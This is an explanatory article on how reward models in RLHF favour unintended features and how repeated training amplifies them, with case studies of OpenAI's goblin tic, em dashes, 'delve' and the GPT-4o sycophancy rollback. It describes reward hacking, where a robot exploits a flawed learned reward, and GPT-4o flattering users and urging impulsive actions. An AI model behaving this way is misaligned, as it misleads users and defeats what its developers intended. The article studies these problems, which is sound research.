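# Detecting unintended preferences in reward models and their growth through repeated training

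## Reward models, unintended features and repeated training

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use it late in a language model's training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers like those that scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model is trained on people's judgements.

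A reward model's score stands in for a quality that nobody can define exactly, and it can rise for unintended reasons. The model may give extra points for length, flattery or a particular word. These are unintended features, which the reward favours although nobody chose to reward them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some signs from early chat models, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", constant hedging and too many apologies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward meant for a playful style also favoured metaphors about goblins.

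Companies train models in several rounds and use one model's output as training data for the next, so even a slight preference of this kind has many chances to grow.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer or to give a consistent mark out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the main parts of the method, fitting a reward model to human choices and then training a language model on its scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this into the three-step recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the language model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these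 rankings provided the training data for a reward model. In the last step, the language model was trained on 31,000 prompts to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual link between these marks and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

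P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the reward model changes a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the model changes more, which narrows the gap between the scores.

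Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only their difference. The level of the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A single reward therefore carries little information, and the useful quantity is the reward gap, which is the average score of answers with a feature minus the average score of answers to the same prompt without it.

The formula can also convert choices into points. If people who see two otherwise equal answers pick the one with a bulleted list 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model adds a fixed bonus of about 0.4 points (the natural logarithm of 60/40) for the list.

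### Training on the score, with a penalty for drift

The language model in training is called the policy, and the answers it generates along the way are rollouts. If the policy pursued the score alone, it would soon write text unlike anything the labelers had compared, and there the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the models part. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

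average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the starting model and β is the optimization pressure. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the push toward high reward stronger. Many other authors, Lambert included, put β in front of the penalty, so that their β is the reciprocal of this one.

This problem has an exact solution, which real training algorithms approximate. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)), so it reweights the starting model's answers by reward. In the bulleted list example, suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers contain a list and that answers with and without lists are otherwise alike. The share with lists rises to 14% with β = 1 and to 46% with β = 5. The share of answers that show a feature is the trait rate, and a rise in it from one stage or model generation to the next is amplification.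 Shapira and colleagues derive a general formula for the change.

The solution implies that an answer the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. It also implies that optimization shifts the model only toward what the reward favors. According to Shapira and colleagues, optimization can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the source has to be in the reward.

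### SFT, DPO and best-of-N

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. At each position in an example, training raises the probability of the next word (or piece of a word), without using a score. InstructGPT's examples came mostly from people, but Lambert describes a large shift since then, with the open model Tülu 3 learning from about a million examples, mostly written by other language models such as GPT-4o. Because SFT trains a model to reproduce every word of an example, the model can pick up the examples' mannerisms as well as their content.

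Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the exact solution above for the reward. With β as optimization pressure, the reward of an answer equals (1/β) × log(π(y)/π_base(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to train the policy directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly have the most influence. Lambert points out that both answers often become less likely, the rejected one more so. Researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither answer. Reading the chosen answers may therefore not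 reveal everything that a model will learn from them.

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the system draws N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. N controls how strongly the reward affects the output, as β does in training. In the extreme case where an answer with a list always outscores one without, lists that appear in 10% of single answers appear in 65% of the winners when N is 10. Rejection sampling, as Lambert uses the term, adds a step in which the developers fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which trains the selection effect into the model.

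### Why a feature that only accompanies good answers earns reward

A labeler who marks A as better than B supplies one bit of information. A may be more accurate, longer, warmer and better laid out than B, and the mark doesn't show which of these properties mattered. The reward model can therefore fit the labels by rewarding any property that is more common in the preferred answers. When concepts are statistically independent, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept, where each term measures how strongly the answer expresses that concept. A concept that merely correlates with the labels also gets a term, so training affects how strongly answers express it.

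The clearest demonstration comes from simulated robots, where the experimenters knew the true reward because they wrote it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks. In one, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It still predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But the robot that maximized its score carried the spoon toward the back of the patient's head and succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward was nevertheless more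 than twice as high for the worse robot, at 277 against 124.

Testing the reward model on unseen comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons contained the same coincidence as the training data. The experiment used a small set of measured inputs and artificial preference labels, so we can infer little about chatbots from its failure rates. The underlying problem is, if anything, harder with text. In another of the three tasks, Tien and colleagues greatly improved the robot's performance by deleting irrelevant inputs from the reward model, but tone and layout can't be deleted from an essay.

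*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) adds two points about the feedback data used for language models. A model can learn a feature that never influenced the labelers, as long as it correlates with their choices. Also, a dataset can measure a preference for a feature only where the two answers differ in that feature. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels contain no information about politeness.

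Labelers may also like the feature itself, since people enjoy agreement and praise. The labels alone may not distinguish a feature that people like from one that only correlates with something they like, and the two may call for different remedies.

### How a habit passes from one stage to the next

The simplest way for a habit to grow is for training to keep rewarding it. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two steps of their method by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. If the new reward still favours the habit, its growth depends largely on which model the drift penalty uses as its reference. In the list example, five rounds at β = 1 raise the trait rate to 46% if each round measures drift from the model it started with, the same as one round at β = 5. If every round measures drift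 from the original model, the rate stays at 14%. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the model after SFT, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. New comparisons may also work against a habit, since labelers who see it in every other answer may begin to mark it down.

Developers commonly reuse rollouts as SFT data, which can also spread a habit without any reward. According to Lambert, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sampled answers from a model near the end of reinforcement learning, filtered them and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. A model trained on such a set learns to imitate any verbal habits that survive the filter. OpenAI names this reuse as one step in its goblin feedback loop. Once a habit is in the examples, removing the reward that produced it is not enough to eliminate it.

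Rollouts can also go into preference pairs. The habit then spreads only if it is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, which can happen even if nobody prefers the habit itself. Lambert reports that the makers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected answers from a far smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. Any mannerism that the large model has and the small one lacks will therefore be more common in the chosen answers. Using a language model as the judge adds a further risk, because such judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

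Finally, developers may use an older model's outputs to train a new one, which is called distillation. In its simplest form, this is SFT on a stronger model's answers. In several recent recipes, the new "student" model writes an answer and an older "teacher" model grades it word by word. A word receives a positive signal if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, so a word the teacher favors would be reinforced each time it fits. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

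Researchers have long worried that repeated training on machine-written text could degrade a model and, at worst, cause model collapse, in which rare facts and styles disappear and small mistakes grow. Lambert thinks collapse can largely be avoided by mixing in human data, using varied teachers and applying strong quality filters. These measures are less reliable against unintended habits, because a filter that scores quality with a biased reward model will let through the habit that the reward model favours.

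### Sparse autoencoders, probes and matched pairs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps when nobody knows what to look for. It is a small network that takes a long list of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning, and rewrites it as a few active features that people can often name. Movva and colleagues use one on preference data. They turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes a text), subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, and train the SAE on the differences. Their SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. They then give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and it suggests a description, such as "uses emojis". They check on 300 pairs whether the description predicts the feature. A short description rarely captures a feature completely, so they recommend looking at the answers themselves before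 drawing conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one feature from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The researcher has to choose the feature in advance. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), researchers trained a probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, from other answers. They then combined the probe's sycophancy score with the original reward, at an adjustable weight, to discourage the behaviour. High accuracy means that the activations contain information that predicts the feature, but it does not establish that the model uses that information. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), researchers therefore also shift the activations along the direction the probe has found to see whether the model's behaviour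 changes.

A matched pair consists of two answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. For example, two answers might be identical except that one blames a program's crash on "a mistake in the loop" and the other on "a little goblin in the loop". If the reward model scores the second answer higher, the goblin wording caused the difference. Ordinary answers do not allow that conclusion because they can differ in several ways at once. Answers with lists, for instance, may also be more thorough. Researchers can also use such contrasts to plant a trait. Bhalla and colleagues wrote new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in a dataset. In each pair, the chosen answer showed a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or talk of goblins, and the rejected answer dealt with the same prompt neutrally. They also had to add the trait to the earlier SFT examples, because preference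 training can hardly teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows. The method's main weakness is that it is hard to change only one feature. Adding a sentence of praise, for example, makes an answer longer as well as more flattering.

### Four questions for every case

To test whether the reward favours the feature, researchers can measure the gap in reward between answers with and without it, preferably using matched pairs. DPO has no separate reward model, so they can instead check whether the feature is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

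A reward gap is only a reason to expect a trait to become more common. Showing that it has requires comparing the model's answers to similar prompts before and after training, because a change in what users ask can also change how often a word appears.

Even if the reward favors a habit, the habit may have come from SFT examples or from an older model's outputs. The most convincing way to test whether the reward caused the rise is to train twice, once with the suspected reward and once without it, keeping everything else the same. This is expensive at the largest companies' scale, so investigators often have to settle for indirect evidence.

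Measuring the reward cannot show whether a feature is a fault or part of what makes an answer good. A longer answer to a medical question may contain a warning that the patient needs, or it may make the same point three times, and a reward model that favours length will raise the score in either case.

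## OpenAI's goblins: a favoured word traced to one reward

From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors in answers about something else. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained how it had traced the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. OpenAI could inspect the reward directly, whereas outsiders who study the words a chatbot overuses have only its answers to work from.

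*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak link to what the conversation calls for. Raw word counts can therefore mislead, because they include appropriate uses, such as mentions of goblins in a fantasy game. When OpenAI's staff looked for other creature words, they found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

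### From complaints to a reward

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, users and staff noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

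OpenAI's second analysis found that the creatures were especially common among users of the "Nerdy" personality. A personality is a style that users can select, set by a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, according to a chart OpenAI published with its account.

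The staff now suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, it gave higher scores to the rollouts that contained either word.

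This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but ChatGPT also mentioned them without it, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. The staff therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose together by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

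A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. OpenAI attributes the tics to its reuse of rollouts as training examples, which let the model learn the words again by imitation.

OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality in March. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the full wording, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely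 and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. It doesn't change the model, so it suppresses the words only while it is in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who enjoy the creatures.

### How concentrated the habit was

The two percentages for Nerdy understate the contrast until one divides mentions by responses:

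(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked it up from the internet, and such a large difference makes that argument convincing.

The ratio is weaker evidence about the reward than the measurements taken during training. The Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose that personality may ask more often about games and fantasy novels. Either could produce a high rate of goblin mentions even if training had no effect. But a prompt that stays the same can't explain why the rate rose during training.

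OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean that "goblin" went from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, or from 4 to 11 per thousand. If ordinary responses had one mention per 100,000, Nerdy responses would have had 78, and most Nerdy users would never have seen the word. If the ordinary rate was one per thousand, a Nerdy user would have seen it about once every 13 responses. The complaints suggest that the word was fairly common in some settings, but they don't establish how often it appeared.

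Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. A drop was to be expected, since total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everybody else. The drop therefore confirms that the prompt brought out the habit, but it does not help explain how the model acquired it.

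### The reward comparison

If the creature words had no connection with the reward, they would have coincided with a higher score in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a higher score in 16 of them, and a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation makes it look less likely than it is, because datasets with similar prompts aren't independent and the staff singled out this signal after looking at several.

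A more serious omission is the size of the effect. A dataset counts as positive whether the goblin answers scored 0.01 or 3 points higher. Under the exact solution in the previous section, training multiplies the odds of a goblin answer by exp(β × reward gap) if the answers are otherwise alike. With β = 1, a gap of 0.1 raises the odds by 11% and a gap of 2 raises them more than sevenfold. Mentions under Nerdy grew almost fortyfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For a rare word, that requires β × gap to total about 3.7 over the training in between. OpenAI reports neither β nor the reward gap, so readers can't judge whether the Nerdy reward was strong enough to cause the whole rise or only part of it.

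It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or playful writing in general. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which rules out differences between questions, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The staff could have repeated the comparison with control words such as "wizard" or "spaceship". If those words went with equally high scores, the reward favoured playfulness in general, and goblins became more common because the model already tended to mention them when it was being playful. Matched pairs of answers, identical except for the word, would test this more directly.

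The answer affects the choice of remedy. If the reward was for the word itself, filtering creature words out of the data works well. If it was for whimsy, some other image could replace the goblins, and only changing the reward would help. OpenAI did both, which was a sensible repair, but if goblins disappear from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible.

OpenAI does not describe how it built the Nerdy reward either. The reward may have come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, or from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. We therefore don't know whether any person ever preferred an answer because it mentioned a goblin.

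### The spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI's main evidence for transfer is that goblin mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt. But both rates would also have risen in proportion if another reward, or a batch of training examples, had made goblins more likely everywhere. Growth in actual use was less uniform, with mentions rising almost fortyfold under the Nerdy personality and less than fourfold under Friendly. This does not contradict the training results, because training rollouts and answers to real users are different samples, and the other personalities have their own prompts. However, OpenAI does not explain the difference.

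Training the model again without the Nerdy reward would resolve most of this uncertainty. If mentions of goblins outside Nerdy then stopped becoming more common, transfer would be the best explanation. OpenAI reports no such experiment, although a short run from a saved intermediate version might be enough. Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, knew the cause in advance because they deliberately planted a goblin trait in preference data.

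GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't have caused the increase. Imitation of earlier rollouts could have, since the SFT data contained creature words, but OpenAI says only that there were "many" examples. To show that these were enough to cause the increase, OpenAI would have to compare their frequency with that in older SFT data, or train a model without them, as researchers have done in smaller experiments on repeated training. The Nerdy reward may also have remained part of GPT-5.5's training, which began before the discovery, or a second reward may have favoured the same words.

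On this evidence, the Nerdy reward very probably contributed to the rise in goblin mentions. It is still unclear how much of the rise it caused and how the habit reached GPT-5.5.

People noticed the habit before any metric showed it. Users complained about GPT-5.1's manner, a researcher remembered seeing mentions of goblins, and employees spotted them again in GPT-5.5. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary faults, which show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training statistic. Nobody tracked the word "goblin" because nobody expected the model to favour it. Automatically comparing all word frequencies between successive models would not have required guessing the word or having access to the reward.

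### What outsiders could infer about the goblins

The instruction in Codex became public shortly before OpenAI's explanation, and people began to guess why it was there. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from that week, collects several theories. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. Another commentator thought the cause was heavy training on programming problems, because engineers like to describe strange behaviour as "cursed". Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, published a plot of creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that the GPT models' use of them had changed.

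The forum post also describes a quick experiment on five GPT models, usually with ten attempts per question. When asked for a creature that starts with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. The older GPT-5.2 was the most inclined to say "goblin", naming it as its favourite word of the form "g...n" in eight of ten attempts. The experimenter took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes bring the habit out, but OpenAI later attributed it to a reward.

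Ten attempts are too few to find an uncommon habit, since a word that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. The questions were also unsuitable because they called for one-word replies, which leave no room for a metaphor. Another user in the same discussion had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and reported goblins in every other turn. Arena could detect the trend because it had far more answers to count, and they came from real conversations. Its plot could not show whether the cause was a rater fond of the word, a coding habit or a personality reward.

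### Em dashes and differences between vendors

The em dash, the long dash that many readers take as a sign of machine writing, has been studied more systematically. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with most models writing on ten topics. In a second condition, Freeburg also told them to write flowing prose without markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

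| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that forbids markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1's rate was within that range. Whether a model overuses the dash therefore depends on which writers it is compared with, so Wu and colleagues ask for a baseline of texts with a similar purpose and audience.

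Freeburg argues that models pick up a tendency to mark boundaries with dashes from the large amount of markdown in their training text. Human feedback then strengthens or weakens the tendency, and in Freeburg's words, "RLHF is the variable that determines the outcome." The differences in the table do not establish this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use different training text, SFT examples and methods of giving feedback. Two companies could use an identical reward and still get different numbers of dashes, for example if one of them fine-tuned its model on answers from an older chatbot that used many dashes. Two different rewards could also lead to the same rate. Freeburg concedes that the companies differ in many respects and that "RLHF" in the paper is shorthand for the combined effect of these differences.

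A comparison within one model family removes some of these differences. Freeburg compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to predict text, with the instruct version, which also went through SFT and preference training. The base version produced 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words and the instruct version produced none. The base rate is based on four dashes in 8,186 words, which could all come from one essay. The instruct result is more reliable, since the two Llama instruct models also produced no dashes in about 40,000 words of the main experiment.

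Dashes became rarer in the only family where Freeburg could compare a model before and after this training, so the study contains no direct observation of feedback making them more common. Freeburg also admits that the theory is hard to refute, because it attributes high rates to feedback that strengthened the tendency and low rates to feedback that weakened it. Models may instead use many dashes because digitized nineteenth-century books contain so many, or because raters think dashes look educated.

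OpenAI's models show why "RLHF" is too broad an explanation for a model's habits. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were both trained on rewards, yet GPT-5.4 used far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1, and fewer than the human average. Mentions of goblins, however, had become much more common by then. Explaining either habit requires knowing which answers earned higher scores, and outsiders don't have that information.

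### "Delve" and the search for a cause

The best-known overused word is probably "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the original writers had. One of these, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in the published abstracts. The rewriting step helped exclude words that had become more common for other reasons, such as "mash", whose use rose tenfold although ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

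To find the cause, Juzek and Ward first looked at the kinds of text that models learn from. The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific papers than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Nor were they especially common in any national variety of English the pair checked, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of African workers who rated answers. Juzek and Ward next measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts. The base version predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's clearly better. This points to something in fine-tuning or RLHF, although the chat version's result may be due to other features of ChatGPT's style.

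In an inconclusive experiment, 201 participants in India showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without the overused words, and they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate the word with chatbots. Wu and colleagues conclude in their review that the mechanism is unsettled.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a method closer to OpenAI's. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the words in the continuations. "Underscore", as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of more than 8,300%. The base model produced about 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million is only one or two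 occurrences. The rise is real, but one more "nuanced" from the base model would have sharply lowered the percentage, so it would help to have the counts behind OpenAI's percentages too.

This procedure doesn't require guessing which word to look for, but a person has to check the results, because the list also included "radar", which the instruct model had merely repeated from a few abstracts about radar. The procedure also doesn't isolate preference training, since the instruct version had been through SFT and safety training too. Juzek and Ward consider these unlikely to change word choice much. However, SFT examples written by another chatbot could well do so, and OpenAI attributes part of the goblins' spread to SFT. A family such as OLMo, whose developers release the model after each stage of training, would allow a cleaner comparison of the versions just before and just after preference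 training.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text containing the overused words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and for 30 of the abstracts they paired a version rich in those words with one of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 judgements after excluding careless participants. Participants chose the version rich in overused words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because that word had also become conspicuous.

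Juzek and Ward report the overall preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all the judgements as independent, even though each participant made up to 20. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between texts, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. They report this result as significant because they compare it with 0%, when the comparison should be with 50%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters prefer these words.

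Even if the preference is real, it is small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points for a whole bundle of overused words. "Underscore" became 29 times as common in the instruct model. To produce that increase in a single stage, a gap of 0.1 would need an optimization pressure of about β = 35. Either the raters behind Llama had much stronger preferences than these participants, or their labels favoured the word for reasons this experiment excluded, or another part of the training contributed.

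## Sycophancy in GPT-4o and a formula for amplification

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy was more harmful than the goblins OpenAI explained a year later, and the company withdrew the updated model. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years, so OpenAI could have tested for it before the release. Shapira and colleagues have since derived a formula for when training on a reward makes such a trait more common.

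### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user asked in jest about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

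During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short post announcing the rollback, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

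A modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.2 points lower than corrections on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total reward, agreeing answers score 0.12 points lower overall, and training makes agreement rarer. At 40%, they score 0.12 points higher, and training makes agreement more common. OpenAI has published neither the weights nor the score gaps, so the real numbers could be very different.

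Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on its offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back every day. The version was known internally as HH.

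The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test.

Some expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Without one, OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against favourable metrics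 and launched the model. It later promised to add such an evaluation and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run without the thumbs reward. The rollback doesn't isolate that reward's effect either, because it removed all the changes at once. The restored version was also one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic, and the reward added in April can't explain that version's sycophancy.

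Memory may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy without any change to the reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. The rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that calls for correction, rose by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how often real memories have this effect. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

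### The covariance formula

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. But their main theorem applies to any trait that can be scored, so it also covers goblins. Let g be the trait score of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let E stand for an average over the starting policy's answers to one prompt.

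The exact solution described earlier multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × r) and divides by a constant, Z = E[exp(β × r)], so that the probabilities add up to one. The average trait score after training is therefore

E[g × exp(β × r)] / Z

Subtracting the average before training, E[g], gives

change = (E[g × exp(β × r)] − E[g] × E[exp(β × r)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance between the trait and the exponentiated reward under the starting policy. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have a larger exponentiated reward. Since Z is always positive, the trait increases exactly when this covariance is positive.

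For a yes-or-no trait, let p be the trait rate before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × r) among answers with the trait, and m₀ the same average among answers without it. The result becomes

change in trait rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

An equivalent form uses the odds, p / (1 − p):

odds after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

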